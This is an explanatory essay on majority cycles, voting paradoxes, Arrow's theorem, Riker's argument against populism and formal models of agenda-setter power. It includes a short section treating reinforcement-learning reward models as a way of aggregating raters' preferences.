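# Incoherent majority will and the power of whoever sets the agenda

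## Majorities, cycles, agendas and reward models: the basic ideas

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. Majority voting is the most familiar way of doing this, and with two options it works well. With three it can go wrong, in a way that the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose that three voters rank the options A, B and C from best to worst:

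- Voter 1: A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, A
- Voter 3: C, A, B

When the options are compared in pairs, A beats B by two votes to one because voters 1 and 3 prefer A. B beats C by the same margin because voters 1 and 2 prefer B. Although A beats B and B beats C, A loses to C two to one because voters 2 and 3 prefer C. This circular pattern is called a majority cycle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) opens with the same three voters.

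Each voter's own ranking is consistent, but a different pair of voters makes up the majority in each vote. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, stresses that a cycle always involves at least three distinct majorities. Whichever option the group adopts, two of its three members prefer the same alternative.

### The order of the votes

A committee whose majority preferences form a cycle still has to decide. Suppose it votes first between two of the three options, and then between the winner and the third. There are three ways to arrange this.

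| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

In a three-way cycle, the option left out of the first vote always wins, because it beats whichever option wins that vote. So whoever chooses which option to leave out decides the result, without casting a vote or changing anybody's mind.

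An agenda is the set of options put to a vote and the order or grouping in which voters consider them. The agenda setter is the person or body that decides the agenda, often a committee chair or a party leader. *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) gives the example of a hiring committee whose chair has no vote but chooses which two candidates the members compare next. With the three voters above, a chair who wanted candidate A would open with B against C.

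Not all legislatures vote this way. *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021) contrasts the pairwise form, which it labels Anglo-American, with a "Euro-Latin" form in which members vote on whether to approve the first option and, if it fails, on whether to approve the second. If each of the three voters approves the first option only when it is their favourite, that option always fails, two to one, and the other two then meet head to head. Opening with A now produces B, opening with B produces C, and opening with C produces A. The agenda setter has as much power as before, but has to order the options differently to get a given result.

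Both examples assume that people vote sincerely, according to their true rankings, but a shrewd voter might not. When C is held in reserve, voter 1 can see that if A wins the first round, C will win the second, which is the result voter 1 likes least. By voting for B in the first round, voter 1 can make B the final winner. If all three voters look ahead like this, the order of the votes still determines the outcome, but a chair who wants A to win should hold back B.

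### Condorcet winners and two ways of counting

Not every group has a cycle. Often one option, called the Condorcet winner, beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes. If voters are sincere, it wins whatever the order of pairwise votes. As Miller explains, a Condorcet winner has to enter the voting at some point, and it then beats the option it meets and every later one. An agenda setter who controls only the order therefore has influence only when there is a cycle.

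A larger example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, has 21 voters and four candidates:

- 3 voters: A, B, C, D
- 5 voters: A, C, B, D
- 7 voters: B, D, C, A
- 6 voters: C, B, D, A

C beats A by 13 votes to 8, B by 11 to 10, and D by 14 to 7. That makes C the Condorcet winner, even though only six people put C first.

The Copeland rule ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. C wins three, B wins two (against A and D), D wins one and A wins none, so C comes first here too. A Condorcet winner always comes first under this rule, because it wins every contest.

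The Borda count, which takes its name from Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, also takes account of how many votes an option gets in each contest. It scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the other options, averaged over those options. B collects 13 votes against A, 10 against C and all 21 against D. That is 44 out of a possible 63, or about 70 per cent. C collects 38, or about 60 per cent. Under the Borda count B wins. (The textbook version, with three points for a first place, two for a second, one for a third and none for a last, gives exactly the same totals.)

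| Candidate | First places | Contests won (Copeland) | Votes across the three contests (Borda) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 24 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 44 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 38 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 20 |

An ordinary election, in which each person votes for one candidate, would elect A, whom 13 of the 21 voters rank last. Few people would defend that result. The choice between B and C is much harder, and theorists have disagreed about it since the eighteenth century.

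If D is taken off the ballot, B's Borda total falls to 23 and C's to 24, so C wins, even though every voter prefers B to D and no voter's preferences have changed. Whoever decides whether D stands therefore decides whether B or C wins. This happens without a cycle: C beats B, D and A; B beats D and A; and D beats A.

An agenda setter can have two kinds of power. Power over the order of pairwise votes depends on a cycle, at least when people vote sincerely. Power over which options appear needs only a procedure whose result can change with the options listed. If cycles turned out to be rare in real life, the first kind of power would matter much less, but the second would matter about as much as before.

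### Arrow's theorem

It is natural to hope for a better rule, one with neither the cycles of majority voting nor the oddities of the Borda count. The economist Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, proved that there is a limit to what any such rule can do. His theorem concerns procedures that take each person's ranking of the options and produce a ranking for the group. It lays down five conditions:

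- The procedure has to work whatever rankings people happen to have.
- Its result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose every preference becomes the group's preference no matter what the others think.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third. This condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

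With more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting meets all of them except the ban on cycles. The Borda count always yields a ranking, but it violates independence, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. One voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D, and two others rank them B, A, C, D. If a first place earns four points and a last place earns one, B leads A by 11 to 10. Then the first voter moves B from second place to last. No voter has changed the order in which they rank A and B, but A now leads by 10 to 9. The first voter may have moved B on purpose to help A. Borda reportedly responded to complaints about such strategic voting by saying that he had meant his scheme for honest people.

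Strictly speaking, independence is about changes in people's rankings while the list of options stays fixed, but removing D in the earlier example changed the list. The two are easy to confuse. Arrow tried to justify the condition with the case of a candidate who dies after the poll, which looks more like a change in the list, and scholars still disagree about whether he mixed them up. Under the Borda count, both kinds of change can affect the result because an option's score depends on how it compares with everything else on the ballot.

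Arrow's theorem applies only to procedures that use rankings alone. If people grade each option, say as good, acceptable or poor, and share an understanding of what the grades mean, ranking the options by their median grade satisfies suitably reworded versions of all five conditions. Arrow accepted late in life that his framework had left this possibility out. His result is therefore narrower than "no voting method is fair", though it covers a great many of the methods people use.

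### How human preferences train a language model

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, first learn to predict text from huge collections of writing. To make them behave as people want, developers then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out in detail. A human rater sees a prompt and two possible responses and picks the better one. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives every response a numerical score. They usually assume that scores and choices are related by the Bradley–Terry model:

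P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here y and z are the two responses, r(y) and r(z) are their scores, and σ converts the difference between the scores into the probability that a rater picks y. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a one-point lead for y gives about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead gives about 88 per cent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

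The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty that limits how far it drifts from its starting point. If the penalty is weak, even a small difference between two scores can change the model's behaviour a lot, so a small error in the reward model may have a large effect. Raters see only a tiny fraction of possible prompts and responses, so the reward model has to extrapolate from those to score the rest.

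Raters disagree partly because they want different things. Suppose 60 per cent of them prefer a blunt answer to some question and 40 per cent prefer a gentle one. The blunt answer is likely to get the higher score, and training then pushes the model towards bluntness for everybody, including the people who prefer gentleness. As Halpern and colleagues argue, fitting a reward model in this situation is a way of combining conflicting preferences into a collective one, which is what a voting rule does. The comparison with voting would not hold if raters differed only through carelessness, because there would then be a single right answer about which response was better. Each choice would be a noisy measurement of that answer, and more data would bring the scores closer to the truth.

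If the three voters from the beginning are raters and A, B and C are responses, two-to-one majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. If every pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score, so the cycle is lost. More generally, under idealised conditions the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, so the responses that developers choose to compare may matter in much the same way as D's presence on the ballot did.

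### Riker's question

William H. Riker (1920–1993) did the most to turn these puzzles into an argument about democracy. He was an American political scientist who helped bring game theory into the study of politics. In *Empirical social choice*, Kurrild-Klitgaard (2014) identifies three concerns in Riker's 1982 book *Liberalism against Populism*: that majorities may cycle, that different voting methods may produce different winners from the same preferences, and that people who understand this can manipulate the result. Riker concluded that voting cannot reveal a will of the people for governments to carry out.

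Whether he was right depends partly on theory and partly on how real electorates, legislatures and committees behave. The answer now also matters to AI developers, because they choose which responses raters compare, how much weight each rater gets and how to treat ties. In both settings, the question is how much of a collective decision comes from what people want, and how much from the procedure and whoever controls it.

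## Riker's case that voting reveals no majority will

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), Riker attacked a view he had once held. By his own account, he gave it up after about twenty years of thinking about the work of Arrow and of the economist Duncan Black. Two of his former students, Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle, judged *Liberalism against Populism* his most seminal book in *William Harrison Riker* (2001).

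Riker used the word "populism" more narrowly than newspapers do. As the economist Pierre Lemieux explains in a review for the Cato Institute, Riker meant the belief that the will of the people ought to be government policy, and that people are free when their wishes are law. Any politician who claims a mandate from the voters for a programme, even a moderate one, is talking like a populist in this sense. Riker's alternative was liberalism, by which he meant the view that voting need only allow people to remove officials.

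His argument against populism has five steps:

1. Every voting method breaks some reasonable condition of fairness.
2. Different methods can pick different winners from the same votes.
3. When majorities cycle, there is no stable winner for a method to find.
4. Nobody can tell from a result alone whether strategic voting or control of the agenda produced it.
5. So nobody can read a result as the will of the people, and a theory that tells governments to enact that will gives them no instructions.

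### Fairness with two options and with more

Riker accepted majority voting between two options. It is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and never makes an option lose because somebody has changed their mind in its favour. But most public questions start with more than two possible answers, so some procedure has to narrow them down. Lemieux points out that a primary election used for this no longer treats all the options alike. The final vote may be fair between the two remaining options, but it shows little about the ones eliminated earlier.

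By Arrow's theorem, every voting method that ranks three or more options from voters' rankings violates at least one of the theorem's fairness conditions. The Borda count, for instance, can reject a candidate whom most voters rank first, a failure listed in Felsenthal's (2010) catalogue of voting paradoxes. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. With two points for a first place and one for a second, B beats A by seven points to six, although three of the five voters rank A first.

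An imperfect voting method can still be useful, just as a slightly inaccurate thermometer can. Riker therefore needed to show that the imperfections are large enough to change who wins.

### Five winners from one set of ballots

A teaching example by the mathematician Joseph Malkevitch makes the point well. Malkevitch (1999), in *Who Should Win This Election*, gives students the ballots of 55 voters, who rank five candidates from best to worst:

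- 18 voters: A, D, E, C, B
- 12 voters: B, E, D, C, A
- 10 voters: C, B, E, D, A
- 9 voters: D, C, E, B, A
- 4 voters: E, B, D, C, A
- 2 voters: E, C, D, B, A

The American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections* column puts the ballots through five methods, and each elects a different candidate.

| Method | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The candidate with the most first places wins | A, with 18 |
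| Two-candidate runoff | The two candidates with the most first places meet head to head | B, by 37 to 18 against A |
| Elimination | The candidate with the fewest first places drops out, those votes pass to the next choice, and the process repeats | C, by 37 to 18 against A in the last round |
| Borda count | A first place earns four points, a second three, and so on down to none | D, with 136 points to E's 134 |
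| Head-to-head majorities | A candidate who beats each of the others wins | E, whose closest contest is 28 to 27 against D |

Under elimination, E goes out first, with six first places. Four of those votes go to B and two to C. D goes out next, and its nine votes go to C. C then has 21 votes, A has 18 and B has 16, so B goes out and all 16 of its votes go to C.

These ballots contain no cycle. E beats all four rivals, D beats everyone except E, C beats B and A, and B beats A. E is therefore the Condorcet winner, and all 55 voters rank it in their top three. The methods disagree only because they count the ballots differently.

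Each of the methods has a sensible rationale, and on these ballots there is a respectable case for choosing D over E. E beats D by a single vote, while D gets 43 votes against C and E gets only 36. Most of the methods also have a visible fault. Plurality elects A, whom 37 voters rank last. The runoff eliminates E at once, although E would beat B by 33 to 22. The Borda result depends on a candidate who has no chance of winning, as it did in the example with 21 voters. If C withdraws, E beats D by 98 points to 93. C's withdrawal would also change the plurality winner from A to B.

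Elimination has the oddest fault, which is that an option can lose by becoming more popular. Suppose that ten of the first 18 voters move C from fourth place to first. C's win should now be safer, but A has only eight first places left and drops out before D does. A's remaining votes pass to D, B goes out next, and D beats C by 33 to 22.

Malkevitch's ballots are a classroom example, and real votes may seldom be like them. But Riker had a real example, which Kurrild-Klitgaard recounts. Scientists on the Mariner Jupiter/Saturn 1977 project, later renamed Voyager, ranked possible sets of trajectories for the spacecraft. Two of four reasonable ways of combining their rankings picked one set, the other two picked a second, and plurality voting would have picked a third.

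Riker imagined an observer called Zeus who knows every voter's true preferences. Even Zeus could not predict the group's choice without also knowing how the votes would be counted.

### Cycles and the missing winner

A defender of majority rule might answer that E, the Condorcet winner on Malkevitch's ballots, is the people's choice, and that the other four methods fail to select it. This reply works only when a Condorcet winner exists.

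Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, describes a country that has to decide whether to escalate a war, end it or carry on as before. Its citizens fall into three groups, any two of which make a majority:

- Doves want to end the war, and would rather carry on than escalate.
- Centrists want to carry on, and would rather escalate than end the war.
- An all-or-nothing group wants to escalate, and would rather end the war than carry on.

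These preferences form a majority cycle, which means that whatever this government does, a majority would prefer something else. An instruction to respect the majority therefore doesn't help the government choose.

Riker thought that situations like this were nearly universal. His earlier article, *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (Riker, 1980), had concluded that an equilibrium of tastes exists "only rarely, if at all". He relied partly on calculations that treat every possible ranking as equally likely, in which the chance of a cycle approaches certainty as the numbers of options and voters grow, and partly on a theorem by Richard McKelvey about choices that involve several issues at once. Later calculations, which allow for voters who are indifferent or who resemble one another, give much lower probabilities. His claim about how common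 these situations are is the most vulnerable part of his case, but the argument from the 55 ballots does not depend on it.

Stable politics is weak evidence against Riker, however. Ingham distinguishes a cycle in people's preferences from a group actually moving from one policy to a second, then a third, and back to the first. A country can have the preference cycle and still keep one policy for decades, perhaps because its rules make change difficult. For the same reason, a hidden cycle is hard to confirm.

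### What a result conceals

A voting record may not show whether an option won because a majority prefers it to each alternative or because of the order of the votes. In *On Riker's Theory of Political Succession*, Nurmi (1983) compares two groups that each vote on a against b, then on the winner against c. In both groups, a beats b and then loses to c, so their records are identical. In the first group, c would also beat b, which makes c the Condorcet winner. In the second, b would beat c, so there is a cycle, and c won because it came last. The records can't distinguish the two groups because neither group votes on b against c.

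The gap grows with the number of options. A parliament that works through n options in this way holds n − 1 votes, but there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. With ten options it holds nine votes out of a possible 45.

Strategic voting further obscures what voters want. On Malkevitch's ballots, D leads E by only two points in the Borda count. If two of the four voters who rank the candidates E, B, D, C, A move D from third place to last, D loses four points and E wins by 134 to 132. Their ballots look exactly like those of two people who really dislike D, so nobody can detect the strategy by inspecting them. D's supporters can respond in the same way. If three of the 18 voters in the largest group move E from third place to last, E loses six points and D leads again.

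Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that any voting method will sometimes reward a voter for misreporting their preferences if it has three or more possible winners and always names one, without using chance or giving one person all the power. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, mentions the exception of drawing one ballot at random and letting it decide, though few electorates would accept this method.

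The theorem shows only that a voter can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences, and Nurmi adds that the voter may need to know a great deal about everyone else's preferences to do so. The Borda count requires less of this knowledge than most voting methods, because a voter who knows who their favourite's main rival is already has a reason to rank that rival last.

### Two claims in one word

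Riker concluded that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty". In his view, nobody can obey the instruction to "do what the people want", because nothing fits that description. Ingham compares it to an order to fetch the largest whole number.

Riker also called vote results meaningless, conflating two claims. One is that no majority will exists. The other is that one may exist, but nobody can know it from the result. Dowding separates the claims by asking which kind of populist each is meant to refute.

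A strong populist thinks that there is one correct way to represent the voters' preferences and that a vote finds it. The objections are that different voting methods can give different results from the same preferences, that there is no neutral way to choose among the methods, and that majority preferences can cycle. If these objections are right, even Zeus, who knows everybody's preferences, could not identify a will of the people, because there isn't one.

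A more modest populist concedes all that and asks only that society agree in advance on a reasonable method and count its winner as the people's will. If a society has adopted the Borda count, the people's will on Malkevitch's ballots is D. Riker replies that somebody may have manipulated the vote. There is then a fact about who would have won if everyone had voted sincerely on a fair agenda, but we can't know it because we see only the ballots.

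A third kind of populist, closer to Rousseau, believes that each citizen votes on what would be good for everyone and that the majority is likely to be right. Riker began his book with a definition along these lines, but as Dowding observes, he soon moved on to votes that express preferences and never really attacked this view.

Gerry Mackie, the political theorist who has written the longest reply to Riker, accuses him of moving from "we sometimes cannot be sure that a result is honest" to "we can never be sure", and Dowding accepts that Riker sometimes reasons this way. Mackie also argues that preferences cannot be wholly unknowable, because people who rig an agenda need a good idea of what the voters want, and so does a scholar who accuses them of it. A more defensible claim is that the result alone does not show whether it is honest, although polls, speeches and private letters might.

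### Heresthetics

Riker coined the word heresthetics, from the Greek for choosing, to name the art of winning by restructuring a choice. He contrasted it with rhetoric, the art of changing people's minds by argument. A heresthetician sets up the situation so that people go along willingly without changing their minds. The three forms of heresthetics are control of the agenda, strategic voting, and the introduction of new issues.

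All three appear in Riker's account of how the convention that wrote the United States Constitution in 1787 settled on a way to choose the president. The delegates, who voted by state, first agreed, eight states to two, that the national legislature would choose the president. By September they had rejected that plan, eight to two, and adopted the electoral college, nine to two. Riker (1984), in *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, gives most of the credit for the change to a group who wanted a president independent of the legislature, and above all to Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania.

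The first tactic was control of the agenda. In July the draft gave the president a seven-year term and banned re-election. William Houstoun of Georgia, with Morris's support, persuaded the convention to decide on the ban before the length of the term. The delegates removed the ban by six states to four. Riker thinks they would almost certainly have kept it if they had already settled on a long term.

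The strategic votes followed at once. The delegates feared that a president whom the legislature could re-elect would court its members, which they called intrigue. James McClurg of Virginia moved that the president serve "during good behavior", which in effect meant for life. The motion lost, but four states voted for it, which required at least ten delegates. According to James Madison's notes, no more than three or four delegates really favoured the idea. At least six, including Madison, had therefore voted against their own opinion. Madison thought many of them wanted to alarm the supporters of legislative election, who now seemed to face a choice between intrigue and something close to monarchy.

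The new issue arose by accident in August, when John Rutledge of South Carolina, who supported legislative election, moved that the two houses vote together. The small states had just won equal representation in the Senate, and a joint vote would have let the larger house outvote it. Rutledge's motion passed by seven states to four, but it turned a question about the president's independence into a dispute between large and small states, and Morris took the chance to bring the small states over to his side. His next motion, for a president chosen by electors, ended in a tie. The convention later referred the problem to a committee made up almost entirely of his allies and sympathisers, which devised the electoral college.

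Riker found a cycle in these votes. Legislative election in its original form had beaten electors in July, the joint ballot beat the original form in August, and electors tied with the joint ballot. The evidence for a cycle is thin because one of the three results is a tie, a month separates the first votes from the last, and delegates came and went in between. Riker also admitted that he could not verify his suspicion that Morris had planned the July manoeuvres. The episode is better evidence that a new issue can break up a settled majority than that anyone designed the outcome. Riker made a similar and more famous claim about slavery, which he thought Lincoln had used to split the Democrats before the 1860 election.

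Heresthetics does not always need a cycle. In one of Nurmi's examples, three voters have these rankings:

- Voter 1: a, b, c
- Voter 2: b, c, a
- Voter 3: c, b, a

The voters choose between a and b, and then between the winner and c. If everyone votes sincerely, b, the Condorcet winner, is elected. But if voter 3 votes for a in the first round, a beats b and then loses to c, which is voter 3's favourite. Voter 1 can prevent this by also looking ahead and voting for b, so the strategy works only against voters who don't anticipate it.

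### What elections are for

Riker still saw value in elections. "The function of voting is to control officials, and no more," he wrote. Voters can remove rulers whose actions they dislike, and that prospect gives rulers a reason not to be oppressive or incompetent. He called this an "intermittent and sometimes random popular veto".

Voters can veto an official even when the election result expresses no coherent will. Suppose that candidate A on Malkevitch's ballots is the sitting president. The 37 voters who rank A last do not agree on a successor, and they may have different complaints. Four of the five voting methods still remove A, though each installs a different candidate. Plurality keeps A in office, which lends some support to the objection that removing officials is as arbitrary as choosing policies. Riker accepted that voters would sometimes remove good officials and keep bad ones.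 Dowding explains that the liberal case requires only that bad officials be more likely to lose office than good ones.

Riker thought populism was dangerous as well as empty, because it lets rulers excuse any tyranny by claiming that the people willed it. He trusted institutions that slow rulers down, such as regular elections, a two-chamber legislature and the division of power between central and local government. In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013) reproduces, he called the constitutional limits inherited from the eighteenth century the main defence against populist excess. He thought it would also help if citizens understood social choice theory, though he expected that to take generations.

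Riker's favourite example of good institutions was the United States Constitution, a preference that Dowding says nobody outside the United States takes seriously. The case for elections as a way to remove officials does not depend on that example, since countries with very different constitutions also let voters dismiss a government.

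## The theory of how an agenda setter gains power

Riker's belief that stable majorities are rare rested largely on theorems about policies that involve several issues. The earliest theorems were about when majority rule settles on a policy, and later ones were about what an agenda setter can get when it does not. These later results vary greatly with how far ahead the voters look, whether the setter can change plans between votes, and which policy applies if every proposal fails.

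### Why a stable winner is rare

Suppose a three-member council is deciding how much to spend on schools, and each member prefers figures closer to their ideal amount. If the members' ideals are 40, 50 and 70 million, 50 million beats any other figure, because two members oppose any move down and two oppose any move up. Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that when a choice varies along one dimension and each voter's support falls away on either side of an ideal point, the median voter's ideal is the Condorcet winner.

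If the council also decides on road spending, each member's ideal budget becomes a point on a map, with school spending along one axis and road spending along the other. Each member prefers whichever of two budgets is closer to that point. Charles Plott, another economist, showed in 1967 that the conditions for a stable winner are then very demanding. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) gives a geometric version for an odd number of voters. A median line is a line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side of it. A budget is unbeaten if and only if every median line passes through it.

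A council of five can meet this condition if its members' ideals (schools first, then roads) balance one another:

- Member 1: 50 and 50
- Member 2: 30 and 50
- Member 3: 70 and 50
- Member 4: 50 and 20
- Member 5: 50 and 90

The ideals of members 2 and 3 lie in exactly opposite directions from member 1's ideal, and so do those of members 4 and 5. Any change from 50 and 50 pleases at most one member of each pair and displeases member 1, so it gets at most two of the five votes.

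But suppose member 3 comes to want 55 million for roads instead of 50. A budget of 49.8 million for schools and 51 million for roads is now slightly closer than 50 and 50 to the ideals of members 2, 3 and 5, so it wins by three votes to two. Every other budget can also be beaten, so one member's small change of mind has left the council without a stable winner.

Having a large number of voters does not by itself solve the problem. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extended Plott's result to voters spread continuously over the map. A budget is stable only if, for any range of directions, the share of voters who want to move away from it in that range equals the share who want to move in the opposite range.

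### A chain of majorities from anywhere to anywhere

Richard McKelvey, a political scientist, proved in 1976 that when there is no stable winner, majorities almost always cycle through the whole range of possible policies, not just a few compromise budgets near the middle. Between almost any two policies there is a chain in which a majority prefers each policy to the one before it.

A council of three is enough to show how this works. Member 1 wants 40 million for schools and 40 million for roads, member 2 wants 60 and 40, and member 3 wants 40 and 60. The current budget is 46 million for each. The agenda setter makes four proposals, the first against the current budget and each later one against the winner of the previous vote. Members vote for whichever budget is closer to their ideal.

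| Budget (schools, roads) | Distance from member 1 | From member 2 | From member 3 | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46, 46 (current) | 8.5 | 15.2 | 15.2 | |
| 53, 53 | 18.4 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 2 and 3 |
| 53, 28 | 17.7 | 13.9 | 34.5 | 1 and 2 |
| 28, 28 | 17.0 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 1 and 3 |
| 71, 71 | 43.8 | 32.9 | 32.9 | 2 and 3 |

Every proposal passes by two votes to one. Total spending ends up at 142 million instead of 92 million, and all three members preferred the original budget. At each vote, two members gain a little while the third loses a lot, and the setter keeps changing which member loses.

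The result also holds when preferences are not measured by distance. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) assumes only that preferences vary continuously and that no two voters share the same preferences, even over a small region. The chain can still end at a policy that everybody likes less than some alternative. Norman Schofield published a related theorem in 1978 about paths made of very small steps, for which the number of dimensions matters more.

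These theorems gave majority rule a reputation for chaos, and Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, responded to the fear that "anything can happen". The existence of a chain does not mean that a setter could use it, however. Feld and colleagues list what the setter would need, and McKelvey had recognised most of it himself:

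- The setter knows what every voter wants.
- Voters support a proposal even if they prefer it only slightly.
- They consider only the vote in front of them.
- The existing policy enters the voting first.
- The setter may make as many proposals as necessary, however extreme.

The fourth condition often fails. Under normal Anglo-American procedure, the existing policy enters the voting last, so whatever the setter proposes has to beat it in the final vote. The budget of 71 and 71 would then lose to the original, three votes to none.

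The number of votes a setter needs also depends on how far away the goal is. Feld and colleagues measure how far a group is from having a stable winner by the radius of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. If a stable winner exists, the yolk's radius is zero. Otherwise, a single vote can move policy at most two radii further from the yolk's centre. In the council of three the radius is about 5.9, so four votes could take the budget at most about 47 from the centre, and the setter above reached about 36. If the yolk were small, moving the budget that far would take far more votes.

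Limits on the size of each change slow the setter further. If the radius is 1 and no proposal may differ from the existing policy by more than 6, the setter can move a policy that is 2 from the centre outward by 2 in one vote. She can move it outward by at most about 0.6 from a distance of 10, and by 0.2 from 30. Moving inward is much easier, since she can bring policy to any point closer to the centre in at most two votes.

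Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small when there are many voters, because the voters' ideal policies then tend to balance roughly, even if not exactly. A majority cycle can then include almost every policy, but the outcomes a setter could realistically reach stay close to the middle.

### Voters who look ahead

McKelvey's voters are easy to exploit because they never ask what the next proposal will be. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, use an example with four policies to show what changes when voters look ahead. The policy in force is z. The setter has no vote, and ranks the policies w, x, y, z from best to worst. The three voters rank them as follows:

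- Voter 1: z, w, x, y
- Voter 2: x, y, z, w
- Voter 3: y, z, w, x

Three voters choose among four options, w, x, y and z. By two votes to one, y beats z, x beats y, and w beats x. Also by two to one, z beats x and y beats w. All three prefer z to w. If they vote without looking ahead, a setter whose favourite is w can move them from z to w by proposing y, then x, then w.

Suppose instead that she has to announce the whole agenda before the voting starts, and that the voters know one another's preferences, so they can work out where each vote will lead. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in a 1984 article that a setter in this position can reach only policies that the starting policy does not cover. Policy A covers policy B if a majority prefers A to B and every policy that beats A also beats B.

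Here z covers w, because z beats w and the only policy that beats z, which is y, also beats w. Although z beats x, it does not cover x, because y beats z but loses to x. The setter's best attainable policy is therefore x, and she can get it by announcing a vote between x and z, followed by a vote between the winner and y. Since x would beat y in the second vote and z would lose to it, the first vote is in effect a choice between x and y. Voters 1 and 2 carry it for x, even though voter 1 prefers z to x.

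No similar agenda produces w. The setter would need a threat, meaning a policy that would beat z if w failed but would lose to w. Only y beats z, and a majority prefers y to w. In general, a setter with a fixed agenda can get a policy only if it beats the starting policy or beats another policy that does, so McKelvey's long chains shrink to two links at most.

Shepsle and Weingast (1981) had already concluded in a conference version of the article, *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, that the way a group constructs its agenda constrains what majorities can produce. How tight this constraint is remains open to dispute. They thought it was loose and that a setter could usually get close to her ideal, but their examples had only three voters. Feld and colleagues calculate that the outcome can lie at most four yolk radii further from the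 centre than the starting policy. In the council of three, this limit puts the budget of 71 and 71 out of reach. With more voters and a smaller yolk, the setter would have even less room.

If every possible policy has to appear on the agenda, the winner must belong to the uncovered set, which contains the policies that no other policy covers. The political scientist Nicholas Miller defined this set in 1980. *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control* (Banks 1985) found that the setter may be unable to reach some of the policies in it.

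These limits apply to agendas in which each vote eliminates one of two policies and the winner faces the next policy. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987), committees and the US Congress often use other types of agenda. If a setter can choose any type that ordinary parliamentary practice allows, her influence grows again, even when voters look ahead.

### A setter who adapts after each vote

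An agenda fixed in advance also binds the setter. A committee chair or party leader can often wait for the result of one vote before deciding what to propose next, and Ali and colleagues examine how much this freedom helps the setter. Their model has a known number of rounds. In each round, the setter proposes an alternative to the current policy, and the winner of the vote carries over to the next round. The winner of the last round becomes law. Neither the setter nor the voters can commit to future actions.

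Backward induction solves a game like this by working out the last round first. In that round a proposal passes if a majority prefers it to the policy in force, so the setter proposes her favourite among the policies that would pass. She proposes y if z is in force, x if y is in force, and w if x is in force. If w is in force, she leaves it in place.

With two rounds left, the voters know all this. Suppose that z is in force and the setter proposes y. If the voters accept, the last round will turn y into x. If they refuse, it will turn z into y. They are therefore choosing between x and y, and because a majority prefers x, the proposal passes. Repeating the argument for each policy and each round gives the final outcomes:

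| Policy in force | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| z | y | x | w |

With three rounds, the setter starts from z and proposes y. Accepting y leads to w, while keeping z leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so y passes. In the second round she proposes x. Accepting x leads to w, while keeping y leads to x, so voters 1 and 3 vote for x. In the third round the vote is directly between w and x, and the same two voters approve w.

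The same proposals would pass with short-sighted voters, but for a different reason. Short-sighted voters would form a new majority each time, whereas here voters 1 and 3 support every step because they know where it leads. The group still replaces z with w, even though all three voters prefer z to w.

Voters 1 and 3 could keep z by agreeing to reject every proposal, which would leave both better off. But the setter would offer y in the last round, and voter 3, who likes y best, would have good reason to break the agreement. Ali and colleagues leave open how far organised voting blocs could prevent this.

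The setter gets her power from a condition called manipulability. Preferences are manipulable if, for every policy other than the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both she and a majority strictly prefer to it. The example meets this condition because the setter and a majority both prefer y to z, x to y, and w to x. Ali and colleagues prove that, with a finite list of policies and no ties in anyone's ranking, a setter who has enough rounds gets her favourite from every starting point if and only if preferences are manipulable. With n policies, n − 1 rounds are always enough.

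If a Condorcet winner exists, preferences are manipulable only when that winner is already the setter's favourite. The setter therefore needs a cycle to get her way against the wishes of a majority.

Preferences on the map of ideal points are almost always manipulable when there are at least three dimensions. The proof begins with small moves at right angles to the direction the setter wants to go, which leave her almost as well off. With three dimensions these moves form a plane, and some majority almost always wants to move somewhere on it, as Plott's result would suggest. The setter can then add a small step towards her own ideal without losing that majority's support.

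This works even if the voters largely agree with one another and the setter's ideal is far from all of theirs. But each improvement has to beat the previous one, so when the yolk is small, she needs many rounds to move policy far.

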